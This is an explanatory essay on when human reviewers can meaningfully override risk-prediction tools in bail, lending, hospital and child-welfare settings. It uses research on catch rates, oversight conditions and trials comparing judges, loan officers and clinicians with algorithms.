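# Human override of risk tools that outperform their reviewers

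## Risk tools, reviewers and what makes an override meaningful

A risk tool is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a defendant missing a court date, a borrower defaulting, a patient bleeding into the brain, or a child coming to harm. Courts, lenders, hospitals and child welfare agencies use these tools to sort large numbers of cases, while a person, called the reviewer, makes the final decision. The reviewer has formal power to accept or reject the action indicated by the tool's estimate. An override is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the indicated action.

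The reviewer is expected to stop the tool's mistakes, and a good tool makes that harder. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, the reviewer should overrule it in five, but does not know which five and gets little practice at finding them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in automated industry in 1983, where engineers installed an automatic controller because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, quotes the passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a warning against treating a human check as a safety net. Whether a reviewer can still stop a wrong decision depends on what they see, know and have time to do, which varies between workplaces.

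### Four decision pipelines

Bail judges in many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates a defendant's chances of returning to court and of avoiding a new arrest before trial. Its inputs include age, the current charge, pending charges, prior convictions and missed court dates. Local officials write a matrix that links the scores to a level of supervision, and the judge has the result at the hearing. New Jersey Courts tell the public that only a judge can decide on release, and that a judge can order detention only if the prosecutor requests it.

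In a common lending arrangement, a credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender sets two cutoffs. Software approves the safest applications, declines the riskiest and sends the rest to a loan officer. The officer may know about a signed job offer or the reason for a missed payment. Facts available to the reviewer but not to the tool are called private information, and they are the most obvious reason to overrule an accurate tool.

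Hospital risk tools may analyze images or monitor a stream of measurements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the flags and the images and decides, under time pressure, whether to intervene. An early-warning system in intensive care monitors patients continuously and raises an alert when risk rises. The clinician there has to catch both false alarms and missing alarms for patients who are getting worse.

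Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help call screeners choose which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and staff receive it as a score from 1 to 20. Under the rules the county's Department of Human Services described in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 triggered a "high-risk protocol". The screener saw that label instead of the number, and the software set the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score was 1 to 12 and every child was at least seven, the default was not to investigate. An intake supervisor could override either default. Investigators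 never saw the score.

### Score, recommendation and decision

Everyday talk of "what the algorithm decided" conflates the score, the recommendation and the decision. The score is an estimate of risk. The recommendation is an action that someone has assigned to a range of scores, using a cutoff or a rule. The decision is what the reviewer finally does.

The PSA shows how separate a score and a recommendation can be. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success*, a guide from an American organisation that helps courts use the tool, states that the PSA provides a score and makes no recommendation to release or detain. The same organisation's *Responsible Use of the PSA* also rejects any recommendation of detention in the local matrix, on the ground that jailing someone before trial requires robust due process. By contrast, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision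 Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) includes the output "No Release Recommended", but changes this to release with monitoring if the charge is too minor for detention to be lawful. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore receive different recommendations, and a judge who rejects a recommendation may still agree with the score.

A recommendation can be wrong because the records behind the score were wrong, because the cutoff suits most cases but not this one, or because the reviewer knows a fact that would have changed the estimate. A bad outcome does not show that a score of 20% was wrong, since one in five people with that score should have one. In what follows, a recommendation is wrong if the other available action would have served the institution's stated aim better. Researchers can often establish this in an experiment but often cannot in the field, because they cannot observe,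 for example, whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released.

Reviewers also differ in how the process depends on them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where nothing happens until the person acts, from a switch, where the process runs to its result unless the person intervenes. A judge signing a bail order is a gate. The Allegheny defaults move the supervisor some way towards a switch, since accepting them takes no new decision. A gate is the stronger safeguard on paper, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" on every case without looking stops nothing, even though the process can't proceed without them.

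### Overriding a case and correcting a system

An override changes one decision before it takes effect. An appeal also concerns one decision, but the person affected usually has to start it, and by then a defendant may have spent weeks in jail or an investigator may have visited a family's home. An audit examines many past decisions and can lead to a new cutoff or a retrained model, which helps people assessed later. Switching the tool off removes its correct recommendations as well as its wrong ones.

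Gaube and colleagues assign these jobs to separate layers of oversight. In their hospital examples, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for a particular patient works in real time. A designer works on the system, tracking the model's performance over many scans and retraining it when it drifts, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to order the retraining. The layers differ in whether review comes before or after a decision takes effect, not in how quickly it happens. Baum and Laux point out that reviewers can still correct individual cases in a batch of decisions held back for review, whereas a review one minute after a decision takes effect can only shape the next one. One layer also cannot replace another. A hospital could monitor drift very well even if its radiologists never caught a misread scan, and the EDPS warns that a sampled audit can miss errors in the cases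 outside the sample.

### A counterfactual definition and two rates

A reviewer who is allowed to reject a risk tool's recommendation has an override power on paper, but that power is meaningful only if the reviewer would use it in practice when the recommendation is wrong. The test for any given recommendation is whether the reviewer would have stopped it had it been wrong.

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight a little differently, as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions". This definition depends on results, so even an excellent reviewer would seem to fail it in a month when the tool makes no mistakes, because there is nothing to improve. The counterfactual definition avoids this problem. As Baum and Laux argue, a watchful person who does not intervene makes no causal difference to that output but would have prevented a defective one, and much of effective oversight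 consists of this kind of watching.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual in a single case. Over many cases, two rates stand in for it:

- Catch rate = wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides ÷ all wrong recommendations.
- False-override rate = right recommendations that the reviewer overrides ÷ all right recommendations.

For a yes-or-no decision, the overall override rate is (1 − *a*)*C* + *aF*, where *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *C* is the catch rate and *F* is the false-override rate. The share of final yes-or-no decisions that are right is *a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*C*.

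*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%. The catch rate was therefore 9.7 ÷ 25, or about 39%, and the false-override rate was 20.8 ÷ 75, or about 28%. Final decisions were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points worse than if everyone had followed the advice. The study excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic but are not a forecast for judges or radiologists.

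The same experiment shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. Participants who saw only the overall advice caught 43.8% of the system's errors, while those who also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, caught 35.4%. Yet the second group made more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%, because it rejected good advice less often. Across the four versions of the display, the differences in errors caught could have been due to chance, but the differences in following good advice were too large for that. A manager who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and had no reason to check whether participants were still catching the system's errors.

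Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, a framework psychologists use to study how people spot faint signals in noise. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, the readiness to object. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious shifts the bias, so they object to more wrong outputs but also to more right ones. Giving them better evidence about the case can help them catch more wrong outputs without objecting to more right ones.

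Much of the research literature uses the term "reliance" instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, a low catch rate is over-reliance and a high false-override rate is under-reliance, and the car buyers showed both.

### What a reviewer needs

The rates measure whether a veto works but do not explain why it fails. The most useful starting point for explaining failure is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and propose four necessary conditions for a person to do that.

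*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if the workplace ignores their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. For example, a loan officer has a pseudo-option if head office routinely undoes their reversals.

*Epistemic access* means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of interviews, call screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them. Even after reading an allegation carefully, such a screener may be unable to tell whether the score already includes a worrying fact.

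*Self-control* means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that exhaustion, intoxication and tedium can undermine it. If a monitoring job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even though nobody has misbehaved.

*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. Someone who overrides a university admissions tool to keep out applicants of a particular race meets the other three conditions but uses the override to do harm.

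On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so the paper sums up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It deliberately leaves words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a parole file call for different things, and it sets aside the question of how much is enough. The list is therefore more useful for finding faults in oversight than for certifying that it works. An inspector can show that a veto is ineffective by finding one condition missing, but confirming all four does not show whether the reviewer catches 10% of errors or 80%.

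The EDPS adopts the goal of risk mitigation and restates Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, but replaces self-control with agency, which means that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This shifts the focus from the reviewer's state of mind to the employer, since the EDPS stresses that operators have agency only if they need not fear consequences for using it.

The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, a prohibition removes causal power, but discouragement is harder to classify, since the advisers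 did not lack self-control. The EDPS's category of agency covers both prohibition and discouragement, though it leaves boredom and fatigue without their own heading. The EDPS returns to those later, when it recommends prompts and simulated anomalies to keep operators alert.

The EDPS also treats reviewers' intentions as a product of their organisations. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare records from 2016 to 2019, staff formally responsible for checking debt notices processed many without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 1,400 professionals in recruitment and credit either a recommender built to reduce bias or one without that correction. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended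 to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer can therefore have information, time and authority and still not look for the errors that the public expects them to stop.

### Three reviewers

Three imaginary reviewers put the definition under strain. Each handles 1,000 cases with a tool that is right in 950 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations stopped (of 50) | Right recommendations overturned (of 950) | Right final decisions (of 1,000) |
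|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees every time | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Tosses a coin | about 25 | about 475 | about 500 |
| Recognises 40 errors, has no time to record a reason | 0 | 0 | 950 |

The first reviewer is a rubber stamp who let 50 errors through, but the record of agreement alone does not show this. Suppose a reviewer has an even chance of catching any given error. The chance of catching none is less than one in a quadrillion if the tool made 50 errors, but one in two if it made only one. A thousand agreements are therefore strong evidence against the reviewer or nearly uninformative, depending on the tool's error rate, which is often unknown. The EDPS makes a similar point about VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases, which could reflect well-placed trust or the absence of independent judgment.

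Agreement with a tool also does not prove reliance on it, because a judge might have released the defendant anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore classifies reliance by what people do when the advice conflicts with their initial decision, which requires a record of that decision. Institutions can also plant known errors, as airport security does when it projects fictional threats onto X-ray images, and count how many the reviewer finds. Either method can expose automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong.

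The coin-tosser would stop half of the wrong recommendations, a better catch rate than the car buyers managed. The definition therefore also has to require that the reviewer would let a correct recommendation stand. The coin-tosser fails this requirement because the false-override rate is also 50%, which in signal detection terms means a sensitivity of zero. An override power is meaningful only to the extent that its use depends on whether the recommendation is wrong, so the catch rate has to exceed the false-override rate. How far it has to exceed it before the reviewer does more good than harm is a separate calculation, and that threshold is harder to meet when the tool is accurate.

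The third reviewer has the skill that the first one lacks but leaves an identical record. Suppose the software accepts an agreement with one click but requires a written justification for an override, and the reviewer has two minutes per case. Then the reviewer recognises 40 errors and stops none. Sterz and colleagues note that severe time pressure can take away causal power itself, and that people who have to file a report after each override may let an error pass if they think they cannot explain their objection well. According to the county's summary of interviews, some Allegheny screeners described a milder version of this, saying they were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with the score required.

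This veto is not meaningful by the counterfactual test, however able the reviewer is. More time might change that, but more training would not. Dropping the demand for reasons is a riskier remedy, because that demand also discourages overrides based on a hunch. Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both a help and a hindrance to fitting intentions. Having to explain a decision can make a reviewer more careful, or merely more compliant.

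## What it means for a tool to outperform its reviewer

The idea that a formula can judge cases better than a trained person is older than the tools now used in courts and hospitals. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in a person's file by judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. William Grove and colleagues pooled more than a hundred such comparisons, from health and human behaviour, in a meta-analysis published in 2000. The rule usually matched or beat the experts, who did clearly better in only a few studies. One advantage of a rule is that it always gives the same answer when it gets the same facts.

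*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A tool can predict fairly well but less accurately than the judge. It can also predict better than the judge without improving the judge's decisions. An average over many studies does not show that a particular county's bail tool outperforms that county's judges.

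### Discrimination and calibration

The share of a tool's predictions that come true is a poor guide to its quality. If fewer than 5% of defendants commit a new offence, a tool that predicts "no offence" for everyone is right more than 95% of the time but helps nobody.

Researchers therefore usually report discrimination in the technical sense, meaning the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed a court date than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with ties counted as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. The tools therefore ranked such pairs correctly about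 64 to 73 times in 100, which is useful but leaves a lot of room for error.

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match what happens. Among people to whom a calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should have the bad outcome. Good calibration and good ranking don't always occur together. A tool that gave every defendant the county's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. If someone halved every estimate from a good tool, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Calibration matters where a cutoff turns the score into a recommendation, because overstated risks push people above the cutoff. Yet very few validation studies of court tools report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

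Neither measure describes the reviewer's performance. A judge issues decisions rather than probabilities, so there is usually no AUC for the judge that can be compared with the tool's. Comparing the judge with the tool requires examining decisions and what would have followed from each.

### Selective labels and omitted payoffs

The reviewer's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A court learns whether a released defendant returned to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. This is called the selective labels problem. Lenders face it too, because they can't observe whether an applicant they declined would have repaid the loan.

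When judges act on accurate information that the tool lacks, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record makes the tool look better than it is. Suppose two men have identical files, and the judge jails one of them because he threatened a witness in the corridor. The other man goes home and attends every hearing. Under this assumption, the jailed man would have behaved just as well, so his detention is counted as a mistake that the tool would have avoided.

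A second difficulty is that the reviewer may have goals that the score leaves out, which economists call omitted payoffs. A judge passing sentence may want to punish and deter as well as prevent another offence. A bail judge might knowingly accept a higher risk of a missed court date so that a parent can go home to a child. Anyone who grades that release only on court attendance will count the judge's trade-off as a prediction error.

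Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by asking volunteers to predict outcomes that the researchers already know, from the same short description that the algorithm gets. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people sometimes matched the algorithm and sometimes did worse. In the best-known study where they matched it, participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which no bail judge does. In studies that withheld this feedback, people were considerably less accurate. None of these experiments included the police reports, victim statements and other loosely relevant material that a real judge has to sort through, so their results are a generous estimate of how accurately people predict in court.

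### Bail judges and a simulated algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the most influential attempt to solve these problems with real decisions. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases. They chose bail partly because the law limits the judge to a narrow question about behaviour before trial, which leaves less room for omitted payoffs than sentencing does. To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges were much more lenient than others.

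A hypothetical example shows why random assignment helps. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 800. Because the assignment was random, both groups of 1,000 should contain the same mix of risks, including risks that no file records. The algorithm then reviews the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is known, and chooses the 100 riskiest to jail. That leaves 800 released, the same number as under the strict judge. If 90 of them missed court, compared with 120 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm chose its 100 extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

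This comparison doesn't require guessing unseen outcomes, but it tests only the additional detentions. The lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons not captured in the algorithm's data, and the calculation leaves those decisions unchanged. To simulate a policy for everyone, the researchers had to assign outcomes to defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They repeated the simulation under different assumptions about what those judges had known.

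In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court could not get both reductions in full, so it would have to choose how to use the improved ranking. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failure to appear, though Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category fell, including violent crime. They also report that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

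The pattern of the judges' errors makes the result easier to believe. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk rather than only from the next most dangerous defendants. Judges also gave heavy weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of minor offenses and detained low-risk people facing serious charges. A model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model reproduces a judge's usual habits without the variation from one case to the next, so some of the human errors probably came from inconsistency.

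### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court made the PSA and its local recommendation available at a random half of first hearings. A court commissioner, whom the research papers call a judge, chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment for release, and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

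An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the following counts. The percentages at the bottom follow from them.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
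| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who never saw the tool's recommendation still made decisions that matched it in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but barely changed how often they imposed cash bail (25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it). The tool seems to have changed which defendants faced cash bail more than it changed how many did.

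To find out whether the altered decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Only the first can be observed. But because of random assignment, the share of defendants who would not be arrested again on a signature bond should be the same with and without the tool, even if nobody knows what it is. So if the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and are not arrested again is two percentage points lower with the tool, the share given needless cash bail must be two points higher. The method gives the difference between the groups, but not the error rate in either.

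The researchers found no statistically significant difference in false negatives, false positives or total errors, and they describe these estimates as relatively precise. The results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

Comparing the judges with the tool alone was harder because the tool never decided a case by itself. When a judge set cash bail but the tool would have released the person, the outcome of release was unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that these missing outcomes allowed, and used both halves of the trial to narrow the range. Even so, the tool alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judges did. Differences in false negatives were generally too small to distinguish from chance.

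Whether this makes the judge better overall depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the judge was reliably better once a needless cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios the evidence was ambiguous, and it did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Someone who considers the two errors equally serious therefore has good evidence that the judge did better on violent crime, but not on new arrests in general.

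Ben-Michael and colleagues call these interim results an illustration of their method, not the trial's final findings. The final report, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), is consistent with them. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group had new criminal activity, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

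### Why the two bail results can both hold

The studies tested very different tools. Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The PSA adds up points for a short list of facts, with the weights rounded so that staff can score it easily. Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County. People with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores.

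That comparison has its own selective labels problem, since it covers only people who spent time out of jail. If judges kept the most dangerous high scorers in jail, the high scorers they released would make the score look weaker than it was. Danser and colleagues present poor classification as a best guess, and it should not be treated as an established finding.

The cutoffs also differed. The New York simulation held either jailing or crime at the judges' level, so it mainly tested whether the tool or the judges ranked defendants better. In Dane County, the tool used a fixed local rule that recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while unaided judges imposed it in about 25%. A rule that much harsher will tend to produce more needless cash bail even if the score ranks people as well as the judge does. The trial is therefore strong evidence against handing decisions to the county's recommendation,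 but weaker evidence against the score, which might have done better with a higher cutoff.

The people the tools were compared with also differed. A tool that outperforms erratic judges may offer little to careful ones, although *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

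The bail decision may also have affected crime less in Dane County than the New York study's simulation assumes. In that simulation, the algorithm prevents crime by jailing the right people, but cash bail does not jail defendants who pay it. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so better predictions could hardly reduce crime by changing the type of bail.

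### Lending, where the model usually wins

Lending offers cleaner comparisons because repayment is easy to record and the lender's goal is easier to state. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), an early version of a paper published in 2022, Liu studied more than 30,000 loans from a large Chinese lender to small businesses. The lender assigned borrowers to loan officers at random, and the data included all the recorded information the officers saw. Interest rates hardly varied, so the important decision was how much to lend.

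Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then tested it on the rest by shifting larger loans to the borrowers it rated safer. In this simulation, the lender's profit rose by at least 38%. Because everyone in it had already received a loan, the simulation largely avoided the problem of declined applicants, but nobody saw how those borrowers would have handled a different amount.

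A second set of models, built to imitate individual officers, showed where the officers fell short. In the first model, 147 variables had strong predictive power, while officers relied on 25 to 56. Officers mostly added up the effects of these variables and missed patterns in which one fact changes the meaning of another. Striking bad news in the accounts was a real warning sign, present for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not, but officers cut loan sizes by more than it justified.

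The officers knew things that were not in the file. They telephoned borrowers and found out more when figures in the accounts were striking. The part of their decisions that recorded facts could not explain strongly predicted how the loan turned out. So although the model used the file better than they did, the 38% gain does not show that the lender would do best without them.

An American car lender ran the experiment that was missing in Dane County by letting software decide some applications alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared the loans the software approved with those approved by the lender's underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) described the design in a conference presentation. The lender, one of the ten largest in the market, randomly sent about two million applications either to the software or to a person, and 140,000 of them became loans.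 The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable (2.7 percentage points), and their default rate was 6.8% lower (1.6 percentage points).

Underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complicated loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply, while the software's stayed fairly steady. This raises doubts about the common arrangement in which software handles the easy applications and passes the hard ones to a person, because at this lender people did worst compared with the software on the hard ones.

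Some of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives rather than their ability to predict. The lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, so they had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under that threshold and offer them low rates. The automated system had no such incentive, and its loans just below the threshold had a default rate eight percentage points lower after three years than the underwriters' loans. A lender could perhaps have closed part of this gap by changing how it rewarded its underwriters.

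"Better" also has a narrow meaning here. The software charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher on average, which raises profit but doesn't benefit borrowers. The figures cover only loans that the lender made, so they leave out reliable applicants whom the software or the underwriters turned away.

### Hospitals and the problem of a true answer

In medicine, a fair comparison depends on whether someone can establish the right answer independently of the clinician. For software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a panel of specialists can later reread every scan, including those the first clinician judged normal. Researchers can then score the software and the clinician against the same answers, so selective labels are a smaller problem than in bail decisions.

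Early-warning systems are harder to judge. Suppose a doctor responds to an alarm and treats the patient, who never deteriorates. The hospital's records show an alarm with no crisis after it. Counting this as a false alarm penalises the system for a success. The same thing happens to a nurse who notices a change early and acts on it. A fair comparison has to estimate what would have happened without treatment, which is another outcome that nobody sees.

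Many medical trials compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who do not. An improvement in such a trial shows that clinicians do better with the software than without it, but not that the software is the better judge. It is therefore no reason to expect that a clinician who disagrees with the software is wrong.

### Predicted removal and actual harm

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score predicts a child's removal from home, not the harm that most people think a child welfare agency is trying to prevent. Removal is a practical target because it is serious, a court has to approve it, and the county has a record of each case. Abuse often happens out of sight, so the county has no complete list of the children who suffered it.

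Removal is a decision by officials, and it is an imperfect measure of whether a child was harmed. A badly hurt child may never be removed because nobody makes another report. Another child may be removed because an investigator misread the home, or because the family had no relatives nearby who could help. If officials have removed children from some kinds of family too readily, a model trained on their decisions will accurately predict that they will do so again. It could therefore have an excellent AUC and still be mediocre at finding children in danger.

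The agency's own actions also affect whether a child is removed. Removals often follow an investigation, so a high score that prompts one can help bring about the outcome it predicted. A screener who closes a case makes removal less likely for a time, whether or not the child is safe. Checking the scores against injuries treated in hospital would test their link with harm more directly, though some injured children are never taken to hospital.

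Critics of the tool have focused on the facts that raise a family's score. For example, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that examined the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* that the tool flagged people who had used county mental health services for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. HRDAG concluded that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents, and objected that families have no way to clear such markers from their record.

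A defender of the tool could reply that these markers may still predict removal. That addresses accuracy, but not the complaint that the county treats a parent's use of public services as a sign of danger. Parents who pay for private treatment may not appear in those records. The criticism also doesn't prove that screeners do better without the tool, since they can look up many of the same records and may hold the same assumptions. The county can't determine whether the tool outperforms them until it specifies whether both are meant to predict removal or harm.

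### What "superior" can claim

The claim that a tool outperforms its reviewers is defensible if it means that the tool makes better decisions on average, on a named outcome, in the population where someone tested it. For the car lender, the claim would be that automated underwriting earned more per loan and led to fewer defaults than the firm's own underwriters did under the incentives they had. This strong finding gives another lender reason to run a similar trial. It does not show that the software would treat borrowers more fairly or do as well in a recession that the test did not cover.

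For tools that issue a yes-or-no recommendation, a claim that the tool outperforms its reviewer also has to specify the cutoff and the relative weight of the two kinds of error. In the Dane County results, the same score could look harsh or lenient depending on the local rule, and the judge's advantage on new arrests became clear only when needless cash bail carried extra weight.

A tool that outperforms its reviewer on average may still do worse on some decisions, and this matters most for overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed Kleinberg and colleagues' data under weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where those mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but the result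 of replacing every decision was ambiguous and depended on how one valued the different outcomes. So even in the data behind the best-known argument for the algorithm, some of the judges' decisions may have been worth keeping.

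## When overriding a more accurate tool improves the result

A reviewer who accepts that the tool is the better judge on average faces a simple argument against ever overruling it:

1. On cases like these, the tool is right more often than the reviewer.
2. When the two disagree about a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right.
3. So the tool is right in most disagreements.
4. The reviewer cannot tell which disagreements are the exceptions.
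5. Rejecting a right recommendation costs as much as accepting a wrong one.
6. Therefore the reviewer should accept every recommendation.

A tool that is more accurate overall than its reviewer must be right more often than the reviewer when the two disagree. But the reviewer may still be able to pick out the exceptions, and wrongly overriding the tool may not do the same harm as wrongly accepting its result. The tool can also stop being more accurate than the reviewer, for instance when its software develops a fault.

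### The arithmetic of disagreement

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, uses the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and discusses how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. The following calculation assumes a yes-or-no diagnosis and independent errors, meaning that a doctor is no more likely to be wrong in the cases the tool gets wrong than in any others. In 100 cases, only the tool is right in 18 (90% × 20%) and only the doctor is right in 8 (10% × 80%). They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 69% of those.

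A doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement makes the same decisions they would have made alone, so accuracy falls to 80%. This policy gives up more accuracy when the tool is better. A tool that is right 99% of the time disagrees with the same doctor in about 21 cases out of 100 and is right in 96% of them.

Selective overriding can produce more accurate decisions than either the tool or the reviewer alone. Suppose that, across 1,000 cases, the tool alone would be right in 90% and the reviewer alone in 80%. The reviewer overrides 40 of the tool's recommendations, of which 30 were wrong and 10 were right. This raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 920, or 92%, even though the reviewer misses 70 of the tool's errors. If all errors are equally serious, overriding improves the result whenever more than half of the overrides are correct.

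Equivalently, the reviewer increases the number of correct decisions only if *C* ÷ *F* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *C* is the catch rate, *F* is the false-override rate and *a* is the tool's accuracy. The catch rate must be more than 9 times the false-override rate if the tool is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is right 99% of the time. The reviewer in the example caught 30% of errors and overturned 1.1% of right recommendations, a ratio of 27. The people judging used-car prices in Mishra and colleagues' experiment needed a ratio above 3 and had one of about 1.4.

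A reviewer who improves the results of one tool can therefore worsen those of a more accurate one. If the hospital replaces the 90% tool with a 99% tool and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer will correct 3 of the tool's 10 errors and overturn 11 correct decisions, lowering accuracy from 99% to 98.2%. The rates might change, though, because the remaining errors could be obvious to any doctor or too subtle for anyone to notice.

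### When the two mistakes have different costs

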